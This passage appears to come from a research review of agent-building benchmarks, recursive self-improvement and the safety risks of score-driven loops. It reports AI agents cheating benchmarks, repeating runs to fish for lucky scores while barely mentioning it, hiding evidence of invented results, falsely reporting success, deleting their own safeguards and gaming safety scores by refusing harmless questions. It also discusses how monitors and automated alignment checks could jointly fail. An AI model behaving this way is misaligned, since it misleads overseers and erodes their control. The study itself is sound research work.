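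The choice can change a ranking considerably. On SWE-Bench, the Meta-Agent Challenge's auditor flagged one of GPT-5.3-Codex's three runs and one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Their averages under three possible rules would be:

| Treatment of flagged runs | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the score | 0.293 | 0.393 |
| Leave the run out | 0.410 | 0.356 |
| Count it as zero | 0.273 | 0.237 |

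Excluding flagged runs would move GPT-5.3-Codex from seventh place to fourth among the nine models, because its flagged run was its worst. A rule meant to keep cheating out of the results would then raise the ranking of a model that cheated. Counting flagged runs as zero avoids this, but it would drop Gemini from fourth place to eighth based on an auditor's judgment that may be wrong.

If an attempt to cheat had no effect, keeping the score makes sense for measuring how well a model can build agents. That score is less useful to someone deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised, because the same attempt might succeed in a system with weaker defences. Reporting the score and the rate of violations separately serves both purposes. Lu and colleagues come close to this by marking flagged runs in their tables, so readers can apply a different rule.

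Any system of penalties also needs a way to correct wrong verdicts. Terminal-Bench lets submitters challenge a verdict and plans to publish its judge so that they can check their runs before submitting them. Publishing the judge makes the process fairer, but it also shows developers which behavior gets flagged. The judge reads only trials that passed, so a failed attempt to cheat will usually go unnoticed.

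### Unknown weaknesses and models that expect a test

*Singularity-Bench* reports that a widely used evaluation framework was open to cheating even with a model as judge, and that five added safeguards stopped every attack its researchers tried. A stronger model may still find an attack that they didn't think of.

If testers keep and share full records, results can be corrected later. According to CAISI, after someone found a loophole in SWE-bench, other researchers checked the published records to see how it had affected the leaderboard. But if records and solutions are public, later models may be trained on the answers to the test.

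Safeguards can also change the behaviour that a test is meant to measure. The Meta-Agent Challenge's maths instructions state that the researchers are monitoring the network. A model may follow the rules because of that warning and break them where it expects no monitoring, so the rate of five flagged runs in 117 may not hold in ordinary use.

Expecting a check does not always deter cheating either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face believed that a grader would examine how they had obtained their answers, and they looked for ways to satisfy the grader. Researchers could measure the effect of warning agents about a check by running the same tasks with and without the warning and monitoring the agents in both cases.

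## How close is agent building to recursive self-improvement?

A well-protected benchmark can show that a meta-agent has built a better agent. For recursive self-improvement, the new agent would also have to be better at building the next one, which most tests of agent building don't measure.

### From Good's machine to the Gödel machine

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea of recursive self-improvement in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He explained why improvement could continue without people, but he didn't establish whether each step would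 be bigger or smaller than the last.

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber turned the idea into an exact design, the Gödel machine. This program has a formal description of its own code, hardware and goal, and it searches for proofs about them. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof search, but only after proving that making the change now will serve the goal better than continuing to search. If the description is accurate, the program should never accept a change whose expected effect is to make it worse.

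But some useful changes cannot be proved useful. STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine test their changes instead of proving them useful, so they can accept a bad change because of luck or a faulty score.

Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for very different things. *The RSI Tax* (2026) applies it to agents that carry notes, skills or an edited harness from one task to the next, with no change to the model. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on training a language model, describes a loop of proposing a change, running it, measuring the result and updating the system. In the strongest form, the update also improves the loop itself. Yi and Gosai, whose RSI Bench has Schmidhuber as an adviser, use the term for AI systems that improve the process that builds them, and they identify that process with research on language models.

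By the loosest of these definitions, recursive self-improvement is already common. By the strictest, no public test has shown it.

### What the next round inherits

A self-improvement loop can improve the harness, the model or the research process that produces them. A new harness takes hours to build and test, but it doesn't change the model's abilities. Training changes those abilities, and later models can benefit from the same training method. Improving the research process means getting better at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, which could speed up work on both harnesses and models.

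*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of the compounding would have to come from better training algorithms. Faster low-level code eventually reaches the limits of the chip, and the supply of human-written training text is limited. But a better rule for updating a model's weights helps every later training run, including the one that produces the next agent. This is a good reason to test algorithm design separately, though better rules may also get harder to find.

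Most agent-building tests cover one step of a harness loop. In HarnessOpt-Bench, the meta-agent and the target model do not change, and nobody runs the next meta-agent inside the finished harness.

STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine let the improved program carry out the next round of improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept improving for longer than a version with a fixed meta-agent, which is a small sign that improvements can build on each other. But neither method changed the underlying model, so both could only make better use of it.

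### When do gains compound?

Suppose each round yields *k* times the gain of the round before. If the first gain is *g*, the total after *n* rounds is

g · (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹)

If *k* is below 1, this total approaches *g* / (1 − *k*). With a first gain *g* of 10 points and *k* = 0.5, the next gains are 5 and 2.5 points, and the total never exceeds 20. With *k* = 0.9, the limit is 100. If *k* is 1, every round adds another 10 points and there is no limit. If *k* is above 1, each gain is larger than the last.

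A loop can therefore improve itself in every round and still not improve much overall. The formula also leaves out time, so a loop with a round every hour could have the same *k* as one with a round every year.

In HarnessOpt-Bench, the same meta-agents worked on three increasingly good starting harnesses, all written by people. On Terminal-Bench, the average gain on the second harness was 43% of the gain on the first, and the gain on the third was 14% of the gain on the second. These results show that a fixed builder finds less and less to improve around a fixed target model. They don't measure *k*, because they don't show how much a better builder would find.

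How close agent building is to recursive self-improvement depends partly on whether a better harness makes a model a better builder, and the evidence is mixed. In HarnessOpt-Bench, meta-agents did not consistently do better in their developer's own harness than in OpenCode. The harness mattered more in Singularity-Bench, where agents build several parts of an AI system. On its scale, where 1 matches human-built systems on average, GLM 5.3 scored 0.656 in Claude Code and 0.373 in Codex, and MiniMax M3 scored 0.607 and 0.223. Some of this difference comes from failed submissions, which count as zero. A self-improvement loop that starts with a harness poorly matched to its model might therefore gain a lot in the first round and much less once the harness works well.

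A benchmark score is also a poor measure of compounding because it cannot exceed 100%. Economists use a quantity without a ceiling, such as the quality of AI algorithms. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, describes the simplest model of this kind. A common way to write it is

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *R* is the amount of research and *c* is a constant. λ measures how strongly progress responds to more research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the quality of the algorithms doubles the number of AI researchers that can run. *R* then rises in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to A^(λ−β).

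If λ is greater than β, each doubling of *A* takes less time than the last, which is the explosion Good had in mind. If the two are equal, growth continues at a steady rate. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer, although progress never stops.

Past growth can help show which case applies. When growth is steady, the growth rate of *A* divided by that of *R* equals λ/β, so this model predicts an explosion after automation if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. Some estimates suggest they have, but the evidence is uncertain, and the prediction assumes that AI can do every part of the research.

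### Two benchmarks with opposite verdicts

*Singularity-Bench*, released in November 2026, concludes that Claude Opus 5.5 "may have the skills needed to reach the singularity", the point at which agents can take full charge of AI development. In December, Yi and Gosai concluded from RSI Bench that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet".

In *Singularity-Bench*, agents start from minimal code and have no internet access. They have 4 to 12 hours and between 1 and 16 GPUs for each of six tasks:

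- **Pre-training.** Train a language model from scratch to predict web text. Its score is perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text, so lower is better.
- **Mid-training.** Train a small existing model further so that it does well after a fixed stage of reinforcement learning.
- **Post-training.** Build a reinforcement-learning system that turns a given model into a better coding agent.
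- **Inference.** Write the software that runs a model with 320 billion parameters for many users. The score is simulated income per GPU-hour.
- **Harness.** Write a coding harness from scratch, which the researchers test with three different models.
- **Cluster management.** Share 16 GPUs among 28 models so that requests finish on time.

The Singularity-Index divides the agent's score on each task by that of a human-built system and averages the six ratios. For perplexity it reverses the ratio, and a failed submission counts as zero. The table's last column shows the same results on RSI Bench's scale, which measures what share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score an agent closes.

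| Task | Human-built system | Its score | Claude Opus 5.5 | Ratio | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | OLMo 2 recipe | 14.17 | 12.77 | 1.11 | 4% |
| Mid-training | PRISM recipe | 0.175 | 0.319 | 1.82 | 17% |
| Post-training | Miles | 0.539 | 0.533 | 0.99 | −1% |
| Inference | SGLang | 8.18 | 11.52 | 1.41 | no fixed maximum |
| Harness | Claude Code | 0.438 | 0.468 | 1.07 | 5% |
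| Cluster management | Dynamo | 0.460 | 0.510 | 1.11 | 9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human-built system on five tasks and roughly matched it on post-training, which gave it an index of 1.25. The other ten agents averaged 0.60. Six of the eleven scored zero on inference.

More than half of the lead in the index comes from mid-training. The reinforcement-learning stage there mostly teaches the model to format its answers, so a model that already uses the right format has a large advantage. Claude Opus 5.5 found formatting problems in its own tests and trained the model to fix them. The PRISM recipe used ordinary web text and code for over half of its training. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore did good development work, but much of the gain is specific to this set-up.

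Claude Opus 5.5's harness has only a very small lead over Claude Code on the harness task. Two of the task's five parts are bug fixes, each attempted with three models, and every successful attempt adds 1/15, or 0.067, to the score. Claude Opus 5.5's harness succeeded in three of the six attempts, and Claude Code in two. With one fewer success, Claude Opus 5.5's harness would have scored 0.401 and lost. It also did worse than Claude Code on the other three parts, which involve writing fast GPU code (0.447 against 0.507).

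The inference result is more impressive. Starting from a slow reference server, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote software that earned 41% more than SGLang. It also cut the 90th-percentile delay before the first word of an answer from 12 seconds to about half a second. But this software had to support only one model on one machine, while SGLang has to support many models and kinds of hardware. The result shows that a model can write excellent specialised software in 12 hours, and a developer may not need anything more general.

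RSI Bench gives agents a working baseline to improve. Its tasks cover ten areas of AI research, from choosing training data to building better evaluators. In one task, the baseline solves 11% of the problems, so an agent that solves 74% closes 71% of the gap to a perfect score (63 of 89 percentage points).

GPT-6.2 Astra did best of 13 models, closing 29.7% of the gap on average. Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On pre-training tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

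Much of the difference between the headlines comes from the two scales. Let *x* be an agent's score, *b* the baseline score and *m* the best possible score. *Singularity-Bench* reports x/b, while RSI Bench reports (x − b)/(m − b). An agent that matches the baseline gets 1 on the first scale, which looks like human-level work, and 0 on the second, which looks like no progress.

Claude Opus 5.5's pre-training result is a gain of about 4% on RSI Bench's scale, using the logarithm of perplexity (the usual training loss) and taking zero loss as the best score. This is in the same range as the 6.2% that Yi and Gosai treat as barely any progress. Over the five tasks with a fixed maximum, Claude Opus 5.5 closed about 7% of the gap to the maximum.

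In RSI Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 closed 25% to 26% of the gap. The benchmark with the more pessimistic headline therefore measured the larger improvement, probably because its baselines have more room for obvious improvements than mature systems such as SGLang.

A low percentage can also be misleading, because the theoretical best is often impossible to reach. Zero loss, for example, would mean predicting every word of a text with certainty. Yi and Gosai report no human scores on these tasks, so the 29.7% doesn't show how far models are behind people. But models are improving quickly, since GPT-6.2 Astra's 29.7% is up from 24.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which was released about a month earlier.

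Neither benchmark demonstrates recursive self-improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 built training systems, but nobody used them to produce its successor, and *Singularity-Bench* acknowledges that its tasks are smaller than recursive self-improvement would require.

### Can models find new methods?

If Chi and colleagues are right that compounding depends on better training algorithms, models will have to discover some. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether they can, using InnovationEval, an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new post-training method. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper.

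On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well. With equal training time and no repeats, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain. It also repeated runs, "purely to fish for better checkpoints" according to its notes, but mentioned this only in passing in its final report.

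Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but none matched the original. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score of any model. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that models are limited by their ability to carry out ideas as well as their ability to come up with them.

This is a single task, and the comparison favours people because it includes SDPO, a published success, but not the many ideas that human researchers tried without success that year. A typical human team with the same budget might also have failed to match SDPO.

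Chi and colleagues cover more ground, with ten research projects that each come with a training algorithm. An agent has four hours on one GPU to rewrite the code, which the researchers then run from the start for up to 12 hours. A score of 0.1 matches the original algorithm and 1 is the theoretical best. Above the baseline,

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × share of the gap closed

Six models, most of them tested at several levels of reasoning effort, averaged 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best with 0.250, equivalent to closing about 17% of the gap. In 124 of 290 attempts, the result was worse than the original algorithm.

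Of the 263 submissions that Chi and colleagues could classify, 141 left the way the model learns unchanged and only adjusted settings such as the length of training or the learning rate. The other 122 changed the objective, the update rule, the training signal or the data, and they averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group. Stronger models made such changes more often, so the changes may not account for the whole difference. With more reasoning effort, the share of submissions that made these changes rose from 8% to 64%.

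The most successful changes may not carry over to other problems. One task trains a model by reinforcement learning to solve a board puzzle. The agents with perfect scores instead used a program to work out the best move for thousands of boards, then trained the model to copy those moves. This is a sensible solution for the puzzle, but it requires a program that can already find the right answers. Developers of a new frontier model rarely have such a program for the abilities they most want to improve.

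*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to exclude such narrow solutions. In each of its 140 tasks, an agent has to improve one component of a machine-learning system, and the improvement has to work in at least three settings. The best human method scores 0.5 and the weakest human baseline scores 0. The final score is the geometric mean over the settings, so a method that scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 gets 0.33 rather than the ordinary average of 0.43.

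The agents could read the complete code of the human methods but were far from reliably beating the best ones. They were better at tuning than at inventing, and more search or computing power did not remove this weakness. The models in the full test, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are now several releases old. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested newer models and got a more favourable result.

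They separated the choice of experiments from the coding. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs them. For comparison, 24 human researchers worked with the same coding agent, at least two on each of eight tasks, and the best human attempt on each task set the standard. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one GPU. The main measure is

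compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

for the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores rose much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So models are quickly getting faster at reaching a given result, but the best result they can reach is improving at a steadier pace.

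Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 final submissions by 18 models. Neither these submissions nor about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs contained a component new to the research literature. The models tuned known methods, combined them or modified a part of one.

The human experts didn't invent anything either, so this is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined several and 8% modified one. Forty hours on a single GPU may be too little to invent a new method, or good results on these tasks may not require one.

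### What could limit the loop?

One argument is that the most important experiments take too long. According to *No Second Run*, pre-training a frontier model uses hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours over several months, and most projects can afford only one full run. A meta-agent can test a harness dozens of times in a day, but it cannot improve a full pre-training run by trial and error.

Even when a run is finished, its score is hard to interpret. Pre-training is meant to produce a model that will improve a lot in later training, and raising the score now can reduce that later improvement. Small test runs are cheaper, but a minor difference at small scale can become a large one over trillions of words.

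*No Second Run* argues that smaller loops can still work inside the big one. While its team trained a 30-billion-parameter model over three months, agents looked for the causes of faults in the software and the data. They helped solve five difficult problems in about a month. The team stopped two early runs, fixed the problems and started again. After the same amount of training, the average benchmark score was 47.8 in the first run, 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. Agents also produced more than 100 billion tokens of training data by working on programming tasks.

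That last contribution does link agents to the next model. But people and agents worked on this project together, and many things changed between the runs, so the scores don't show how much the agents added. *No Second Run* counts the whole project, including its researchers, as the system that improves itself, whereas Good's machine would have to improve itself without human researchers.

Another reply is that better choices of experiments can make up for scarce computing. If a multiplier of 2.3 applied in a company, a month of experiments would achieve what otherwise takes more than two months. Claude Opus 5.5 also needed only about half of the baseline's computing for its pre-training result in *Singularity-Bench*. But both results come from small models, and the savings may not carry over to large ones.

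Trammell also argues that automating research would let a huge number of AI researchers work at once, but that they would help only if they could divide the work, avoid repeating each other and combine their results. Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let more experiments run at once, but they don't make a single long experiment finish sooner.

He distinguishes three outcomes. If methods for working in parallel improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the explosion in the simple model still happens. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion happens later. If they only keep up with ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate forever. Few people have studied which of these applies, and the question is still open.

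AI models have some advantages over human researchers. A new copy of a model starts with all the knowledge the other copies have, and it can read their code and results immediately. But copies of one model tend to overlook the same things, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would.

A small experiment in *Singularity-Bench* shows how much coordination can matter. It repeated the inference task but required the agent to delegate at least five pieces of work to helpers. With helpers, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 7.31 to 10.32, even at a lower reasoning setting than in the main test, while GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 9.70 to 2.09.

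Claude Opus 5.5 gave most of the helpers that wrote or tested code their own GPU. GPT-6.1 Sol kept all the GPU work for itself and assigned its helpers small improvements to the existing server. When it worked alone, it had replaced that server with a much faster one in the first hour. Each setup was run only once, so the exact differences mean little, but adding helpers clearly doesn't improve results automatically. The result for Claude Opus 5.5 also supports the reply to Trammell, since better models may be better at organising each other.

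The remaining argument concerns judgement, because researchers usually have to find their own problem and their own way to measure progress, while a test such as RSI Bench supplies both. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring function in four of their tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four tasks this could be chance. Their tests also don't cover choosing which problem to work on.

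That choice matters because, as Anthropic points out, a poor initial direction can waste a lot of time and resources. One test suggests that models are weaker at making it. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what people published in 2026. The models predicted broad directions well but were much worse at predicting specific approaches. This measure is imperfect because it would count a good idea that nobody else had as a mistake.

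A loop might also work with ordinary judgement if it can run enough experiments, since a failed idea wastes only computing time. But the system must be able to tell which results are real. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. In InnovationEval, both models repeated runs to get a better score by chance. A loop that keeps such results may report gains in every round even though each new agent is no better at research than the last.

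## What are the risks when a self-improvement loop is driven by a score?

A loop that mistakes lucky scores for progress mostly wastes computing time. It becomes dangerous if a flawed score makes the system less safe and every later version starts from the result. The threat develops in four steps, and the evidence gets thinner with each one:

1. **A search optimises a flawed score.** Researchers have documented this many times, for example when the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the marks that exposed invented results.
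2. **The flaw becomes part of the next version.** Experiments show that this can happen, but not how often it does in practice.
3. **That version helps to build or judge its successor.** Companies already use models in this way on a small scale. The claim that serious flaws would get through unnoticed rests mainly on argument.
4. **People check less as the pace rises.** This is mostly a prediction.

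Suppose a shop uses a meta-agent to improve its customer-service agent, and scores each version by the share of requests it settles within ten minutes. Refunds above $100 need a manager's approval, which often takes longer. A version that skips the approval scores higher, so the meta-agent keeps it and builds later versions from its code. The shop then has the agent write the tests for its successor. The tests don't cover approvals, because the agent's instructions no longer mention them. A new version arrives every day, so the manager looks only at the score. All of this can happen without any agent intending harm.

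### Do self-improving agents become less safe?

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that could rewrite part of their own harness (their standing instructions, their rules for memory, or their tools and written procedures). The assistants had access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, an assistant first worked through ordinary tasks and could update its harness after feedback. The researchers then switched off the updates and gave it tasks in which habits from the earlier ones could do harm. For example, an assistant may need to combine several private records to prepare for a medical appointment, but it should not do so to answer an employer's question.

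A second copy of each assistant, which could not update itself, attempted the same safety tasks. The researchers tested three models with three kinds of update. The self-updating assistants completed more tasks than the fixed copies in every combination but one. In every combination, they also had safety failures that a model judge traced to an earlier update, while the fixed copies stayed safe.

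The researchers' method partly guarantees this contrast. They began with safety tasks that the fixed assistant had passed, then reworded them up to five times, looking for a version that the updated assistant would fail. This kind of search for weaknesses, called red teaming, shows that a useful update can cause unsafe behaviour later, but it gives little evidence of how often that would happen in ordinary use. Monitoring the assistants' written reasoning caught unsafe behaviour with few false alarms.

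Changing a model's weights can have a similar effect. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared the safety of models before and after they trained on data they had generated. All of them became less safe, and safety kept falling as training went on.

Small losses could add up over many versions. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a system that loses 1% of its safety compliance per generation. The share left after *n* generations is

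0.99ⁿ

which is about 0.61 after 50 generations, a loss of roughly 40%. The 1% is an assumption, not a measurement. But the example does suggest a better way to test. A comparison with the previous version would probably miss a 1% drop, while a comparison with the original would show a gap of almost 10% after ten generations.

The survey also argues that evolution removes safeguards because they reduce performance, but this applies only to safeguards that lower the score. In *Phantom Guardrails* (2026), a self-improving harness acquired a guard against a pattern that broke no rule, and the guard had no measurable effect on the task score. Selecting by score doesn't favor removing such a guard, or keeping a useful one if the score doesn't measure what it prevents.

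One remedy is to put the important safeguards where the loop can't edit them. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* recommends this for real-world use, along with a review of the new code, because an agent that edits its own harness may delete safety restrictions written there. In the shop, the payment system could refuse any large refund without a manager's code. Even if the meta-agent deleted the approval step from the harness, the agent still couldn't pay out the money.

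### Making safety part of the score

Another remedy is to have the search optimise safety too. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) did this with a method based on Meta Agent Search. Starting from seven hand-written designs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten new ones in each of 20 rounds. Each design got one score for capability and another for safety, which was the share of attack prompts it answered safely according to a model judge. The search grouped similar designs and built on those in each group with the best trade-offs between the two scores.

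The harness alone made a large difference to safety. The seven hand-written designs had safety scores between 18.0% and 40.8%. Rosser and Foerster report that the search raised the safety score by 79.4% relative to the safest hand-written design, averaged over three searches, each with its own capability benchmark. The table compares the best score of any hand-written design with the score of the design chosen at the end. Helpfulness is measured on a separate benchmark that exposes designs that are safe only because they refuse to answer.

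| Capability benchmark | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 78.0 → 62.0 | 40.8 → 86.0 | 87.2 → 83.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 81.6 → 84.0 | 40.8 → 84.4 | 87.2 → 76.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 32.4 → 36.8 | 40.8 → 49.2 | 87.2 → 86.8 |

Rosser and Foerster write that capability stayed the same or improved, but the design chosen on DROP did worse at reading than six of the seven hand-written designs. On MMLU, helpfulness fell by 11 points. GPQA was the only benchmark where safety rose without a clear loss elsewhere, and that gain of 8.4 points is small enough to be partly luck.

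The safety score could also be gamed. One design scored 95.2% on safety, apparently by apologising and refusing to answer many harmless questions, but only 49.6% on helpfulness. Rosser and Foerster noticed this and excluded the design, which would have looked like the best result without the helpfulness benchmark.

They also ran the search with the safety score reversed, so that unsafe answers counted as good ones. It found designs that were capable and easy to attack. This shows that a design can score high on capability and still be unsafe, so a developer who measures only capability could pick one by accident. It doesn't show that an ordinary search drifts towards vulnerable designs, because this search was set up to find them.

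How a search combines the two scores matters as well. If it adds them up, a gain in one can pay for a loss in the other. A harness that scores 90 for working code and 50 for security would beat one that scores 70 and 68. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, instead chose the final harness by its weaker score:

H† = arg max min(f_func(H), f_sec(H))

Here f_func is the share of programs that pass their functional tests, and f_sec is the share that withstand a known attack. The second harness wins under this rule, 68 to 50. The method kept several harnesses with different priorities during the search, so it didn't settle on one trade-off too early.

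On two benchmarks of secure programming, the method beat other harness searches by more than 10%. Optimising only for working code also improved security slightly. Because the two goals mostly aligned, these benchmarks are a fairly easy case.

High scores for working programs and for secure programs don't show how many programs are both. If 80% work and 70% are secure, the share that is both could be from 50% to 70%. Yu and colleagues therefore report that share separately.

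A system can also overfit to a fixed set of attacks. In *MaMa*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) added a second agent, the attacker, that looks for new attacks on each design. The attacker takes over one agent in a multi-agent system and rewrites its instructions. The meta-agent then revises the system to withstand the strongest attacks found. In one case, the attacker took over a planning agent whose orders reached the other agents unfiltered, so the meta-agent added a safety agent to check those orders. Across six environments, the final systems were safer under attack than the initial designs and did about as well on their tasks as systems optimised for performance alone. They also held up against stronger attackers than the one used in the search.

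### Using the loop for safety research

The same kind of loop can work on alignment, the problem of making models behave as their developers intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents at a time worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them in runs of about 30 minutes on one GPU, and shared the results.

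The researchers measured each fault with three to five benchmarks. They scored each method by the geometric mean of its normalised gains, as in MLS-Bench, so that agents could not neglect any benchmark. They disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions, and another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked their code before each run.

The researchers also kept one benchmark per fault secret. The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark for all ten faults. The researchers then used these benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so the later tests are better evidence. One of those tests used Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. The chosen methods reduced almost every fault in that test, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.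 When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so the variety of measures seems to have been essential.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

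The comparison gives the agents a large advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts and therefore partly due to luck. On three of the seven faults, no human proposal both improved the score and preserved the model's abilities, but a researcher who could run a few tests might have fixed that. The cost difference is more convincing, since an agent cost about $4 per hour and the researchers received $150.

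A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by luck. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. A lucky resubmission was the only form of cheating that got a method into the top three.

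A loop driven by a score can make models safer if there are several good measures and the searcher can't see all of them. But it needs a benchmark for each fault, and there are no benchmarks for faults that nobody has discovered. Some faults may also appear only after days of independent work, which would make experiments on them slow. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability. The work first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised faults.

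### When one model helps to judge the next

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on the Petri audit. The released version scores 72%.

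This is close to the threat chain, because a model helps determine how its successor behaves. The outcome was good as measured by Petri, the available measure, but Petri was also the score that Claude Sonnet 5 was optimising. A fault that Petri doesn't detect could have remained or got worse without affecting the result.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute examine what could go wrong if this became routine. In the plan they consider, each generation of agents gathers evidence that the next one is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). The new generation then helps to assess the one after it. They argue that the plan could end with a dangerous model that everyone believes is safe, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

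The argument concerns tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding what a test in a simulated office shows about a much more powerful model. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Some may also be hard to anticipate because no human researcher would make them.

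Combining results from many tests creates a further problem, because the tests may all fail together. Suppose ten tests each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If they share one blind spot, perhaps because copies of the same model designed them all, the chance is still 30%. The overall conclusion could therefore be badly wrong even if each test report is correct.

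Bowkis and colleagues point to errors in current models as early signs. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can catch most such errors fairly easily. Later models may plausibly make subtler ones in safety research, but this is still a prediction.

Further experiments usually correct such errors in science, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that here the decisive experiment would be to release the dangerous model and see what it does. This is a good reason not to rely on trial and error for the most powerful systems, though researchers can still learn a lot from weaker models. Chen and colleagues accept the distinction and chose their ten faults partly because benchmarks exist for them, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

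Automated checks are already replacing some human ones. People could not have rerun all 1,601 methods in that experiment, so copies of Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed them. These checks may well be more thorough than a tired person's, but the copies could miss the same problems the agents miss.

### How soon could AI take over AI research?

The faster research goes, the less time people have to check it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They count AI researchers as superhuman when a company would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid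 progress.

Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, close to 2^0.8. The same calculation for METR's full range gives factors from 1.2 to 2.4.

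They used several methods to turn this into a date:

| What the method extends into the future | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported gains in staff productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Growth in AI's contribution per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
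| The group's full model, limited to runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The dates are fairly close together, but the methods are not independent, because most rely on METR's estimate or on what AI companies report about themselves. If those figures are too high, most of the dates are too early.

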